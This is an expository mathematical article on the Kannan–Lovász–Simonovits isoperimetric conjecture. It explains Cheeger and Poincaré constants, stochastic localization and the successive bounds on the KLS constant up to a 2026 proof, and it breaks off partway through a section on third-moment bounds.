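# The mathematics of the 2026 Microsoft proof of the KLS conjecture

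## What the conjecture says and which constants it bounds

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture concerns cutting convex bodies in two. A body is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Each cut has a ratio, which is the area of the cut divided by the volume of the smaller piece. The conjecture states that the best hyperplane cut has a ratio within a constant factor of the smallest ratio any surface can reach, and that the same constant works for all convex bodies in all dimensions. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits posed it in 1995 in *Isoperimetric Problems for Convex Bodies and a Localization Lemma*, and it arose from work on randomized algorithms for computing volumes. Song and Zhang proved it in October 2026 in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*.

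The proof works mostly with functions rather than cuts. It mainly uses the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function in terms of the size of its gradient, and the lowest eigenvalue of a differential operator. A classical equivalence then turns a bound for functions into a bound for cuts.

### Bottlenecks, flat and curved

Two unit squares in the plane, one unit apart and joined by a straight corridor of width w, form a dumbbell. A cut across the middle of the corridor has length w and leaves an area slightly above 1 on each side, so the ratio of cut length to area is below w. As the corridor narrows, this ratio goes to zero, although the overall extent of the figure hardly changes. Lee and Vempala (2018) use this shape as their example of bad isoperimetry in *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture*.

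A straight cut can separate the dumbbell at its bottleneck, but for some other shapes straight cuts are a poor guide to the best cut. One example is a disc inside a ring, with a narrow gap between them bridged by a few thin spokes. A circle drawn in the gap crosses only the spokes, while any straight line that cuts off a sizeable piece has to run through a good deal of solid material.

Neither shape is convex. By a classical theorem of Brunn and Minkowski, if parallel hyperplanes slice a convex body in n dimensions and v(t) is the (n−1)-dimensional volume of the slice at height t, then v(t)^(1/(n−1)) is a concave function of t. A concave function cannot fall and then rise, so the body has no waist where the slices shrink and then grow again. The theorem covers only flat cuts, while the KLS conjecture concerns cuts by curved surfaces.

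### Log-concave measures and the Cheeger constant

The natural setting for the conjecture is the class of log-concave probability measures, which is a little wider than the class of uniform measures on convex bodies. A probability measure μ on n-dimensional space is log-concave if it has a density e^(−V) with V convex. V may take the value +∞, so the class includes the uniform measure on a convex body, where V is constant inside the body and infinite outside. It also includes Gaussian measures, for which V is quadratic. One reason for using the wider class is that it is closed under projection. For example, if a random point is uniform in a cube, its projection onto a diagonal is log-concave but not uniform.

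A measure is isotropic if it has mean zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. This is only a normalization, because if μ has mean b and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the map x ↦ Σ^(−1/2)(x − b) makes it isotropic and keeps it log-concave.

To measure the boundary of a set A, thicken the set by a small distance r, look at how much mass it gains, and divide by r. The limit as r goes to zero (the lower limit, if the limit does not exist) is the boundary measure μ⁺(A). The Cheeger constant of μ is

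h(μ) = inf μ⁺(A) / min(μ(A), 1 − μ(A)),

where the infimum runs over all ways of splitting the space into A and its complement. A small h means a bottleneck. Write ψ(μ) = 1/h(μ). The KLS constant ψ_n is the largest value of ψ(μ) over all isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n.

Conventions vary in the literature. In their 2018 survey, Lee and Vempala write ψ for h itself, while Klartag and Lehec (2024), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, call 1/h the "Cheeger constant". In the 1995 paper, the denominator is the product of the two volumes divided by the total volume, which changes the ratio by at most a factor of 2.

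In its geometric form the conjecture is that some universal constant c > 0, a number that depends neither on the dimension nor on the measure, satisfies

h(μ) ≥ c · inf μ⁺(H) / min(μ(H), 1 − μ(H)) for every log-concave μ,

where H now runs over half-spaces only. The right-hand side is easy to estimate. The ratio for a half-space depends only on the projection of μ onto the line perpendicular to its boundary. That projection is a log-concave measure on the line, and for such a measure with standard deviation σ the best ratio is 1/σ up to a universal factor. The best flat cut is therefore, up to that factor, one perpendicular to the direction in which μ is most spread out, and its ratio is about 1/√‖Cov(μ)‖, where ‖Cov(μ)‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For an isotropic measure this is about 1. The conjecture thus reduces to a statement without half-spaces: h(μ) is at least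 a universal constant for every isotropic log-concave μ, or in other words ψ_n stays bounded as n grows.

The constant factor is necessary because half-spaces are not exactly optimal for the uniform measure on a simplex, as Lee and Vempala point out. Half-spaces are exactly optimal for Gaussian measures, as Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved in the 1970s.

### The same conjecture for functions

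The Poincaré constant C_P(μ) is the smallest number C for which

Var_μ(f) ≤ C ∫ |∇f|² dμ

holds for every locally Lipschitz function f. If a function changes slowly from point to point, the inequality limits how much it can vary overall.

A bottleneck makes C_P large. On the dumbbell, let f equal −1/2 on one square and 1/2 on the other, and let it rise linearly along the corridor. The gradient vanishes outside the corridor, so the integral on the right is w/(2 + w), while the variance is close to 1/4. Dividing gives C_P ≥ 1/(2w). If the corridor disappears, no finite constant works. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives the one-dimensional case, where a function that is 0 on one of two separate intervals and 1 on the other has positive variance but zero gradient wherever there is mass.

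Linear functions play the part that half-spaces play for cuts. Take f(x) = θ·x with θ a unit vector. The gradient has length 1 everywhere, and the variance is that of μ in the direction θ. Choosing the direction of largest variance gives C_P(μ) ≥ ‖Cov(μ)‖ for any measure at all. The KLS conjecture in its Poincaré form is the reverse bound,

‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ C ‖Cov(μ)‖ for every log-concave μ,

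with C universal. No function, however complicated, beats the best linear function by more than a constant factor.

It is enough to prove this for isotropic measures, where it becomes 1 ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ C. For a general μ with covariance Σ, the bound follows from applying the isotropic case to f composed with the linear map Σ^(1/2). By the chain rule, this composition multiplies the squared gradient by at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the factor ‖Cov(μ)‖ in the general statement.

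Covariance can bound the Poincaré constant C_P of a convex body much more tightly than diameter can. Payne and Weinberger proved in 1960 that C_P ≤ diam²/π² for any convex body, with no dimensional factor. An isotropic cube has sides of length √12 and squared diameter 12n, so their bound grows linearly with the dimension, but the cube's true Poincaré constant is 12/π² in every dimension. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) note in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* that the squared diameter of an isotropic regular simplex is of order n², so the diameter bound is even weaker there.

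### The operator L

Suppose that V is smooth and finite everywhere. The Laplace operator of μ is

Lu = Δu − ∇V·∇u,

the ordinary Laplacian plus a drift term. An equivalent formula is Lu = e^V div(e^(−V)∇u). When one integrates Lu against μ, the factor e^V cancels the density, and ordinary integration by parts leaves

∫ (Lu) v dμ = −∫ ∇u·∇v dμ.

Swapping u and v does not change the right-hand side, so L is symmetric. Setting v = u shows that −L has no negative eigenvalues. Constant functions have eigenvalue 0. The lowest non-zero eigenvalue, λ1, is the minimum of ∫|∇f|² dμ / ∫f² dμ over functions f with mean zero, and by the definition of the Poincaré constant that minimum is 1/C_P(μ).

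The first eigenfunction f therefore attains the Poincaré constant, however large it is. This function has mean zero and satisfies Lf = −λ1 f, and if ∫f² dμ = 1 then ∫|∇f|² dμ = λ1. Proving the conjecture means showing that λ1 cannot be close to zero when μ is isotropic and log-concave.

For some measures, such as the exponential distribution, λ1 is not an eigenvalue, because no function attains the minimum. Bizeul and colleagues therefore approximate the measure by convolving it with a narrow Gaussian, multiplying the density by a very wide one, and recentring and rescaling the result. The new V is smooth, and its matrix of second derivatives lies between two positive multiples of the identity, so −L has a discrete list of eigenvalues and a first eigenfunction. A Poincaré bound that does not depend on the two multiples also holds for the original measure, by taking the limit.

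Applying integration by parts twice gives the Bochner identity,

∫ (Lu)² dμ = ∫ ‖∇²u‖² dμ + ∫ (∇²V ∇u)·∇u dμ.

Here ∇²u is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and ‖·‖ is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. The identity settles the case where μ is strongly log-concave, meaning that ∇²V is at least t times the identity matrix for some t > 0. When u is the normalized first eigenfunction f, the left side is λ1². On the right, the first term is non-negative and the second is at least t∫|∇f|² dμ = tλ1. Hence λ1 ≥ t, and C_P ≤ 1/t.

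For the standard Gaussian, t = 1 and the bound is sharp. For the uniform measure on a cube, V is constant, so t = 0 and the bound gives no information. Kook and Vempala (2025), in *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities*, describe the KLS conjecture as a refinement of the 1/t bound that replaces 1/t with the covariance and is still informative at t = 0.

### From functions back to cuts

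Cheeger proved in 1970 that good isoperimetry implies a good Poincaré inequality: C_P ≤ 4/h². The argument is short and does not need log-concavity. Let f have median 0. Each level set {f > s} is a cut, and adding up the boundary measures of these cuts over all levels s gives at most ∫|∇f| dμ. The definition of h bounds each boundary from below, and the sum becomes

h ∫ |f| dμ ≤ ∫ |∇f| dμ.

Now let f₊ be the positive part of f and apply this to f₊², whose gradient is 2f₊∇f₊. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

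h ∫ f₊² dμ ≤ 2 (∫ f₊² dμ)^(1/2) (∫ |∇f₊|² dμ)^(1/2),

so ∫f₊² dμ ≤ (4/h²) ∫|∇f₊|² dμ. The negative part obeys the same bound, and the variance of f is at most ∫f² dμ.

Deducing the geometric conjecture from a bound on the Poincaré constant C_P requires the opposite direction, which is false for general measures. Consider a density on [−1, 1] that equals a small number δ on the interval (−δ, δ) and a constant slightly above 1/2 elsewhere. A cut at 0 has boundary measure δ and leaves half the mass on each side, so the Cheeger constant h is at most 2δ. But the dip is so narrow that concentrating a function's increase there does little to raise the ratio of its variance to its gradient energy. A criterion of Muckenhoupt, which Roustant and colleagues state with explicit constants, gives C_P ≤ 6 for every small δ, so C_P stays bounded as h goes to zero.

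A log-concave density cannot have such a dip, and the converse does hold for log-concave measures. Buser proved it for curved spaces in 1982, and Ledoux later found a dimension-free argument based on heat flow. Let a particle start at x and move by Brownian motion with drift −∇V, and let P_t f(x) be the expected value of f at its position after time t, so that P_t = e^(tL). Ledoux's argument compares two estimates of how much P_t smooths the indicator function 1_A, which is 1 on a set A and 0 elsewhere.

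Log-concavity supplies an upper estimate. Start two particles at x and y and drive them with mirror-image noise. Because V is convex, the drift never pushes them apart, and they are likely to meet soon. From this it follows that P_t f has slope at most 1/√t whenever |f| ≤ 1. Integration by parts turns the slope bound into a statement about sets:

Var(1_A) − Var(P_t 1_A) ≤ √(2t) μ⁺(A).

If A has little boundary, heat takes a long time to blur it.

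The Poincaré constant supplies a lower estimate. On mean-zero functions P_t shrinks every component by a factor of at least e^(−λ1 t), so Var(P_t 1_A) ≤ e^(−2t/C_P) Var(1_A). Set t = C_P/2 and combine the two, using Var(1_A) = μ(A)(1 − μ(A)):

(1 − 1/e) μ(A)(1 − μ(A)) ≤ √C_P · μ⁺(A).

The product μ(A)(1 − μ(A)) is at least half the smaller of its two factors, so h ≥ 0.31/√C_P, or roughly ψ² ≤ 10.1 C_P.

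With slightly better constants, Kook and Vempala state the equivalence for log-concave measures as

1/4 ≤ ψ²/C_P ≤ 9,

where the lower bound is Cheeger's and the upper one is due to Buser and Ledoux. De Ponti and Mondino (2019), in *Sharp Cheeger-Buser type inequalities in RCD(K,∞) spaces*, sharpened the slope estimate and brought the 9 down to π. For the conjecture any fixed number would do. Since the inequalities hold for each measure separately, ψ_n² is comparable to the largest C_P among isotropic log-concave measures in dimension n, and one is bounded exactly when the other is.

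Emanuel Milman strengthened the converse further by showing that, for a log-concave measure, it suffices to bound the variance only for functions whose slope is at most 1 everywhere. This gives a third formulation of the conjecture, in terms of concentration. If X is an isotropic log-concave random vector, f has slope at most 1 everywhere, and f(X) has mean zero, then the probability that |f(X)| exceeds t is at most 2e^(−ct), where c is a universal constant.

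### Three measures on the line

Both constants can be computed in one dimension. Bobkov showed that half-lines are the best cuts for a log-concave measure on the line, and that the density is a concave function of the mass to its left. The ratio of the density at a cut to the smaller of the two masses on either side is therefore lowest at the median m, so h is twice the density at m. The table gives the results for three measures, each with variance 1.

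| Measure | C_P | h | ψ²/C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | π/2 ≈ 1.57 |
| Uniform on [−√3, √3] | 12/π² ≈ 1.22 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 | π²/4 ≈ 2.47 |
| Centred exponential | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

For the Gaussian, Lu = u″ − xu′. The first eigenfunction is u = x, which satisfies Lu = −u, and C_P equals the variance. For the uniform distribution on an interval of length ℓ, the operator is the second derivative, with zero slope required at both ends. The first eigenfunction is a half-wave of a sine, and C_P = ℓ²/π². Here ℓ = 2√3, and the ratio Var(f)/E[f′²] for a linear function f is about 18 per cent below C_P.

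Shifting the exponential measure so that its density is e^(−y) on y ≥ 0 changes neither constant. The density at the median is 1/2, so h = 1, and Cheeger's inequality gives C_P ≤ 4. The test functions f(y) = e^(ay), with 0 < a < 1/2, give the matching lower bound. The variance of f is 1/(1 − 2a) − 1/(1 − a)², and the integral of its squared derivative is a²/(1 − 2a). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(1 − a)². As a tends to 0, f becomes nearly linear and the quotient tends to 1, the variance of the measure. As a tends to 1/2, the quotient tends to 4. So C_P = 4, with equality in Cheeger's inequality, and the near-optimal functions are exponentials whose variance comes mostly from far out in the tail.

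These values carry over to high dimensions because the Poincaré constant of a product measure is the largest Poincaré constant among its factors. A product of n centred exponentials is isotropic and has C_P = 4 for every n. The universal constant in the Poincaré form of the conjecture must therefore be at least 4.

### Sampling, thin shells and slices

The ball walk originally motivated the conjecture. It draws a random point from a convex body by repeatedly picking a random point in a small ball around the current point and moving there if it lies in the body. Lee and Vempala (2019) state in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* that, up to logarithmic factors, n²ψ_n² steps are enough for an isotropic body when the starting distribution is already fairly close to uniform. With ψ_n bounded, this becomes n², which is the best possible because the cube needs that many steps.

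The conjecture also implies two other well-known statements about high-dimensional bodies. For an isotropic log-concave random vector X the mean of |X|² is n. The Poincaré inequality with f(x) = |x|², whose gradient is 2x, gives

Var(|X|²) ≤ 4n C_P.

If C_P is bounded, then the thin-shell conjecture holds, which means that the length |X| typically differs from √n by no more than a constant, so most of the mass lies in a spherical shell of constant width. The slicing conjecture, which goes back to Bourgain in the 1980s, is that every convex body of volume 1 has a flat slice whose (n−1)-dimensional volume is at least a universal constant. Eldan and Klartag derived it from the thin-shell conjecture, and Ball and Nguyen derived it more directly from KLS. KLS is the strongest of the three and was proved last. Kook and Vempala date the proof of the slicing conjecture to December 2024 and that of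 the thin-shell conjecture to July 2025.

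## 1995 to 2023: localization and the first bounds that grow slowly

Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved a first upper bound in the 1995 paper where they stated the conjecture. They showed that ψ(μ) ≤ √Tr Cov(μ) / ln 2 for every log-concave measure μ. The covariance matrix of an isotropic measure has trace n, so ψ_n ≤ 1.45√n. By 2023 the bound had come down to a constant times √log n. Some papers give these bounds for ψ_n and others for the largest Poincaré constant C_P among isotropic log-concave measures, which is of order ψ_n². The 1995 bound is of order √n for ψ_n and n for C_P. Below, C and c are positive universal constants that may change from line to line.

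### Needles

The 1995 proof rests on a localization lemma, which reduces an inequality in n dimensions to one on a line. Kook and Vempala trace its main idea, repeated bisection, to Payne and Weinberger. Suppose two functions g₁ and g₂ have positive integrals over n-dimensional space. When a hyperplane rotates half a turn about a fixed (n−2)-dimensional subspace, its two sides change places, so at some angle it divides the integral of g₁ equally. The integral of g₂ is still positive on at least one side, and the bisection is repeated there. With a suitable choice of subspaces, the pieces shrink to a segment, along which both functions still have positive integrals against a weight ℓ^(n−1), where ℓ is an affine function. This weight is the cross-section of an infinitely thin truncated cone, and the weighted segment is usually called a needle.

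One proves an isoperimetric inequality this way by assuming that some cut violates it, writing the violation as two positive integrals, and deriving a contradiction on a needle. For a log-concave measure whose support has diameter D, the one-dimensional calculation gives h ≥ 2/D.

Needles can be too long to give a good bound. Lee and Vempala point out that a needle cut from an isotropic measure could have variance close to n, which would make its Cheeger constant only of order 1/√n.

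Bobkov later showed how to get a bound below √n using the length |X| of a random point X. His inequality bounds C_P by a constant times E|X|·√Var(|X|). The first factor is at most √n, and the second is the typical width of the thin shell. Guédon and Emanuel Milman bounded this width by Cn^(1/3). Together, these results bound C_P by a constant times n^(5/6), and hence ψ_n by a constant times n^(5/12).

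### Localization in small random steps

*Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog* (Eldan, 2012) replaced the bisections with a continuous random process called stochastic localization. Eldan's version rescales each step by the inverse covariance. Lee and Vempala introduced the simpler version described here.

Let μ have density ρ, draw a point X from μ, and let W_t be a Brownian motion independent of X. Set

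c_t = tX + W_t.

An observer who sees c_t but not X has a noisy measurement of X, since c_t/t equals X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/t in each direction. By Bayes' rule, the density of X given c_t is proportional to ρ(x) exp(−|c_t − tx|²/2t). Expanding the square and absorbing into the normalization whatever does not depend on x leaves

p_t(x) = (1/Z_t) e^(c_t·x − t|x|²/2) ρ(x).

At time 0 this is ρ. As t grows, the observer learns more about X and p_t contracts towards a single point.

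A conditional density averages back to the original one, so E p_t(x) = ρ(x) for every x and t. In fact p_t(x) is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. If a_t denotes the mean of p_t, then for a suitable Brownian motion B_t

dp_t(x) = p_t(x) (x − a_t)·dB_t.

At each instant the process multiplies the density by 1 + (x − a_t)·dB_t, a linear function that equals 1 at the current mean and has a random slope. The total mass does not change, because x − a_t averages to zero under p_t. Accumulating these factors produces the quadratic term in the exponent, because the logarithm of 1 + ε is about ε − ε²/2 and the square of (x − a_t)·dB_t contributes |x − a_t|² dt.

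If ρ = e^(−V), then p_t = e^(−V_t) with ∇²V_t = ∇²V + t·Id, whatever the value of c_t. So p_t is strongly log-concave with constant t, and its isoperimetry improves with time even if nothing is known about that of μ. This follows from an inequality of Brascamp and Lieb, which states that a measure with density e^(−V), V strictly convex, satisfies

Var(f) ≤ ∫ (∇²V)^(−1)∇f·∇f dμ.

When ∇²V ≥ t·Id, the right side is at most (1/t)∫|∇f|² dμ, so C_P ≤ 1/t. The Bochner identity gives the same bound.

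### The covariance equation

The covariance matrix A_t of p_t starts at the identity when μ is isotropic. The mean moves according to da_t = A_t dB_t, and Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives

dA_t = ∫ (x − a_t)⊗(x − a_t) [(x − a_t)·dB_t] p_t(x) dx − A_t² dt.

The second term always shrinks the covariance. The first is random, and its size depends on the third moments of p_t.

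For a standard Gaussian μ, the density p_t is proportional to e^(c_t·x − (1+t)|x|²/2). This is a Gaussian with random mean c_t/(1+t) and deterministic covariance 1/(1+t) times the identity. Its centred third moments vanish, so the equation for A reduces to dA/dt = −A² with A = 1 at time 0, whose solution is again 1/(1+t).

For the centred exponential distribution on the line, by contrast, the third moment is 2, so the equation at time 0 is dA = 2dB − dt. An observation that points towards the long tail increases the variance. In n dimensions, such fluctuations in many directions may together make the largest eigenvalue ‖A_t‖ much larger than 1. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality gives the bound ‖A_t‖ ≤ C_P(p_t) ≤ 1/t, which is useless for small t.

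### From the covariance back to the original measure

Chen (2021), in *An Almost Constant Lower Bound of the Isoperimetric Coefficient*, gives a clear outline of how these facts bound ψ(μ). It suffices to consider sets S with μ(S) = 1/2. Since the densities p_t average to ρ, their boundary measures average to μ⁺(S). Each p_t has Cheeger constant at least c√t, and therefore

μ⁺(S) ≥ c√t · E min(p_t(S), 1 − p_t(S)).

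The argument can still fail if p_t already has almost all of its mass in S or outside it, because the minimum is then close to zero. The random value p_t(S) starts at 1/2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its variance accumulates at a rate of at most ‖A_t‖. If the integral of ‖A_t‖ from 0 to T is below 1/64 with high enough probability, then p_T(S) probably lies between 1/4 and 3/4. It follows that h(μ) ≥ c√T, or equivalently ψ(μ) ≤ C/√T, and so the Poincaré constant satisfies C_P(μ) ≤ C/T.

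Everything now depends on how long the covariance stays under control. Eldan's answer uses the third-moment constant τ_n, the largest Hilbert–Schmidt norm of E[(θ·X) X⊗X] over unit vectors θ and isotropic log-concave X. Klartag and Lehec (2022), in *Bourgain's slicing problem and KLS isoperimetry up to polylog*, prove the estimate for the simple process. They replace the largest eigenvalue, which is not a smooth function of the matrix, with

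Φ_t = (1/β) log Tr e^(βA_t),

which lies between ‖A_t‖ and ‖A_t‖ + (log n)/β. With β = 2 log n it starts at 3/2. While ‖A_t‖ ≤ 2, a rescaling of p_t shows that its third moments are at most a constant times τ_n, and these push Φ_t upwards at a rate of at most 8τ_n² log n. By time 1/(32τ_n² log n) this drift has added at most 1/4. The accumulated noise reaches another 1/4 with probability at most e^(−1/(Ct)), so ‖A_t‖ exceeds 2 only with that tiny probability. On this rare event the cap 1/t still applies, and so the expectation of ‖A_t‖ is bounded up to a time

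t₁ = c/(τ_n² log n).

The logarithm is the price of controlling n eigenvalues at once.

Taking T = t₁ gives Eldan's inequality ψ_n ≤ Cτ_n√log n, or C_P ≤ Cτ_n² log n. Eldan also bounded τ_n² by a constant times the sum of σ_k²/k for k from 1 to n, where σ_k is the thin-shell constant in dimension k and σ_k² is the largest value of Var(|X|²)/k. Guédon and Milman's bound σ_k ≤ Ck^(1/3) makes the sum at most of order n^(2/3), which gives ψ_n ≤ Cn^(1/3)√log n. The same argument would have given ψ_n ≤ C log n if the thin-shell conjecture had been known at the time.

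### Better control of the largest eigenvalue

Lee and Vempala tracked Tr(A_t²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues, instead of using the thin-shell constant. This sum starts at n, and its square root is at least ‖A_t‖. By Itô's formula, its expected growth rate is at most E(X·Y)³, where X and Y are independent draws from p_t, recentred to have mean zero. For log-concave vectors, a third moment is at most a constant times the 3/2 power of the second, so this rate is at most C(Tr A_t²)^(3/2). With a separate estimate of the noise, this bound keeps Tr(A_t²) below 4n until a time of order n^(−1/2). Until then ‖A_t‖ ≤ 2√n, so the integral of ‖A_t‖ up to a small enough multiple of n^(−1/2) is small. This gives ψ_n ≤ Cn^(1/4), or C_P ≤ C√n.

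Chen followed the higher powers Tr(A_t^q). They also start at n, but the largest eigenvalue is at most the q-th root of this trace, so the starting value contributes only n^(1/q). Chen also introduced a second estimate of the growth. Since p_t is strongly log-concave with constant t, the expected growth rate of Tr(A_t^q) is at most 2q²/t times its current value. This growth is only polynomial in t, so the process can run somewhat longer than the earlier estimates allowed.

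The argument is an induction on the exponent. If ψ_k ≤ αk^β in all dimensions k up to n, then

ψ_n ≤ C√q · α√log n · n^(β − β/(8q)), with q = ⌈1/β⌉ + 1.

Starting from the 1995 exponent β = 1/2, the first round has q = 3 and lowers the exponent to 23/48. Each round costs a factor of order √log n, up to the dependence on q, and the gains shrink as β does. After ℓ rounds the bound has the form (Cℓ log n)^(ℓ/2) · n^(16/ℓ). The best choice of ℓ is about √(log n / log log n), which gives

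ψ_n ≤ exp(C√(log n · log log n)).

This grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, but faster than any power of log n.

### Averaging over the eigenvalues

Klartag and Lehec reached a power of log n by averaging over all directions. They first bounded the thin-shell constant σ_n. An earlier inequality of Klartag's bounds Var(|X|²) by four times the sum of ∫ x_i (−L)^(−1)x_i dμ over the coordinates, where L is the Laplace operator of μ. When x_i is expanded in eigenfunctions of −L, the operator (−L)^(−1) multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1/λ. The thin-shell constant can therefore be large only if the coordinate functions have a sizeable share of their mass at low eigenvalues.

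Let F(λ) be the average share below λ. Klartag and Lehec proved that

F(λ) ≤ C(E|a_t|²/n + λ/t) for every t > 0.

The noisy measurement explains why such a bound should hold. Slowly varying functions of X can be estimated well despite the noise. If the coordinates consisted largely of such functions, a brief observation would be enough to predict X well, and the mean a_t would be far from the origin. But E|a_t|² grows at the rate E Tr(A_t²), which is at most Cn up to time t₁. After t₁, the inequality E(X·Y)³ ≤ (3/t)Tr(A_t²) implies that E Tr(A_t²) grows by at most a factor of (t/t₁)³.

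Choosing the best t for each λ and integrating gives σ_n² ≤ Ct₁^(−4/5). By Eldan's results 1/t₁ is at most Cσ_n² log² n, so the thin-shell constant appears on both sides:

σ_n² ≤ C(σ_n² log² n)^(4/5).

Solving for σ_n gives σ_n ≤ C log⁴ n. Passing from thin shells to ψ_n adds another factor of log n, so ψ_n ≤ C log⁵ n.

The exponent depends on the constant 3 in the growth estimate. Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala (2022), in *A Slightly Improved Bound for the KLS Constant*, lowered this constant to 2√2. They also showed that just after t₁, |a_t|² grows much more slowly than the estimate allows, which roughly halves the effect of the constant on the exponent. Their bound is ψ_n ≤ C log^3.2226 n.

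Klartag (2023), in *Logarithmic bounds for isoperimetry and slices of convex sets*, then made better use of strong log-concavity to prove ψ_n ≤ C√log n, or equivalently C_P ≤ C log n. The table gives both forms of each bound, without constant factors.

| Year | Source | ψ_n | C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan and colleagues | n^(1/2) | n |
| 2012 | Eldan, with Guédon and Milman | n^(1/3) √log n | n^(2/3) log n |
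| 2017 | Lee and Vempala | n^(1/4) | n^(1/2) |
| 2021 | Chen | exp(C√(log n · log log n)) | the same form, with a larger C |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | log⁵ n | log¹⁰ n |
| 2022 | Jambulapati and colleagues | log^3.2226 n | log^6.4452 n |
| 2023 | Klartag | √log n | log n |

### The improved Lichnerowicz inequality

Klartag calls C_P ≤ 1/t the log-concave Lichnerowicz inequality, by analogy with a result in Riemannian geometry. The improved inequality is

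C_P(μ) ≤ √(‖Cov(μ)‖ / t)

for every measure μ that is strongly log-concave with constant t. The right side is the geometric mean of 1/t, which was known, and ‖Cov(μ)‖, which the KLS conjecture predicts up to a constant. It never exceeds 1/t, because ‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ 1/t. For a measure with ‖Cov(μ)‖ = 1 and t = 1/log n, it lowers the bound on C_P from log n to √log n.

The proof starts from the Bochner identity for the normalized first eigenfunction f:

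λ1² = ∫ ‖∇²f‖² dμ + ∫ (∇²V ∇f)·∇f dμ.

The derivation of C_P ≤ 1/t simply drops the Hessian term. Klartag keeps it and applies the Poincaré inequality to each partial derivative of f, which yields

∫ ‖∇²f‖² dμ ≥ λ1 (∫ |∇f|² dμ − |∫ ∇f dμ|²) = λ1² − λ1 |∫ ∇f dμ|².

Substituting this into the identity cancels λ1². The term with ∇²V is at least tλ1, so what remains is

|∫ ∇f dμ|² ≥ t.

The average gradient of f is therefore not too small, but it also cannot be too large. For a unit vector θ, integration by parts gives ∫ θ·∇f dμ = λ1 ∫ f(x) θ·x dμ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of this is at most λ1²‖Cov(μ)‖. Hence t ≤ λ1²‖Cov(μ)‖, which is the improved inequality because λ1 = 1/C_P(μ).

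If |∫∇f dμ|² were always at least a fixed fraction of ∫|∇f|² dμ = λ1, the same upper bound would give λ1‖Cov(μ)‖ ≥ c, which is the KLS conjecture. Klartag describes an eigenfunction with this property as having a preferred direction. For a general log-concave measure, t may be 0, in which case the lower bound on the average gradient gives no information. Stochastic localization supplies a positive t.

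### How the pieces combine

Let μ be isotropic and log-concave, and write M_t for the mean of a function f under p_t. Since the p_t average to the original density, the variance splits into two parts:

Var_μ(f) = E Var_{p_t}(f) + Var(M_t).

The mean M_t is a function of the random vector c_t = tX + W_t. Poincaré constants are subadditive for sums of independent vectors, so that of c_t is at most t²C_P(μ) + t. The gradient of M_t with respect to c_t is ∫(x − a_t)f(x)p_t(x) dx, whose squared length is at most ‖A_t‖Var_{p_t}(f), and hence at most Var_{p_t}(f)/t. The Poincaré inequality for c_t then bounds Var(M_t), and altogether

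Var_μ(f) ≤ (2 + tC_P(μ)) E Var_{p_t}(f).

If t is at most a constant times 1/C_P(μ), localization preserves the variance of every function on average, up to a constant factor.

One cannot yet replace Var_{p_t}(f) with C_P(p_t) times the average of ∫|∇f|²p_t, because C_P(p_t) and this integral are both random and may be large together. Emanuel Milman's theorem removes the difficulty. Some function f with slope at most 1 everywhere has variance at least cC_P(μ), and for this f the integral never exceeds 1. Therefore

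C_P(μ) ≤ C · E C_P(p_t) ≤ C · E √(‖A_t‖/t),

where the last step is the improved Lichnerowicz inequality.

Now take t = t₁ = c/(τ_n² log n). The expectation of ‖A_t‖ is bounded at this time, and Eldan's inequality guarantees that t₁C_P(μ) is at most a constant, as the argument requires. The result is

C_P(μ) ≤ C√(τ_n² log n).

Eldan's inequality bounds C_P by τ_n² log n, the square of the new expression. The improvement comes entirely from replacing 1/t with √(‖A_t‖/t) at a time when the covariance is still bounded.

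The constant τ_n itself obeys a bound in terms of C_P. Fix an isotropic log-concave X and a unit vector θ, and let B = E[(θ·X) X⊗X]. Then ‖B‖² is the expectation of θ·X times the quadratic function BX·X. Since θ·X has mean 0 and variance 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz and Poincaré inequalities give

‖B‖² ≤ √Var(BX·X) ≤ √(C_P · E|2BX|²) = 2√C_P · ‖B‖,

and so τ_n² is at most four times the largest C_P. Let P be this largest value, which the 1995 bound shows to be finite. The inequality above becomes P ≤ C√(P log n), and dividing by √P and squaring gives P ≤ C log n, or ψ_n ≤ C√log n.

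In the 2023 paper, Klartag stops the process at a time of order 1/(ψ_n² log n), so τ_n does not appear in the final estimate. Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, keeps τ_n in the same inequalities and states the result as C_P ≤ Cτ_n√log n. A better bound on third moments then directly improves the bound on C_P, and the dimension-free third-moment bound found in 2026 lowers it to C√log n. The remaining √log n comes from the time t₁, after which the argument no longer controls the largest of the n eigenvalues.

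## 2024 to July 2026: a dimension-free bound on third moments

The proof of the bound on the third-moment constant τ_n in terms of C_P applies the Poincaré inequality only to quadratic functions. So τ_n stays bounded if Var(X·MX) ≤ C‖M‖² for every symmetric matrix M. When M is the identity, this inequality is the thin-shell conjecture, Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn. Work on this case led to a method that, by July 2026, gave the inequality for every M.

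### Guan's covariance bound

Up to 2023, the arguments kept the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix A_t of stochastic localization below 2 only up to the time t₁, and relied on weaker growth estimates after it. Guan (2024), in *A note on Bourgain's slicing problem*, bounded the eigenvalues on average, and did so for all time:

E Tr(A_t²) ≤ Cn for every t > 0.

For t ≥ 1 this follows from ‖A_t‖ ≤ 1/t. The hard range is between t₁ and 1, where the earlier estimates allowed the left side to grow by a power of t/t₁.

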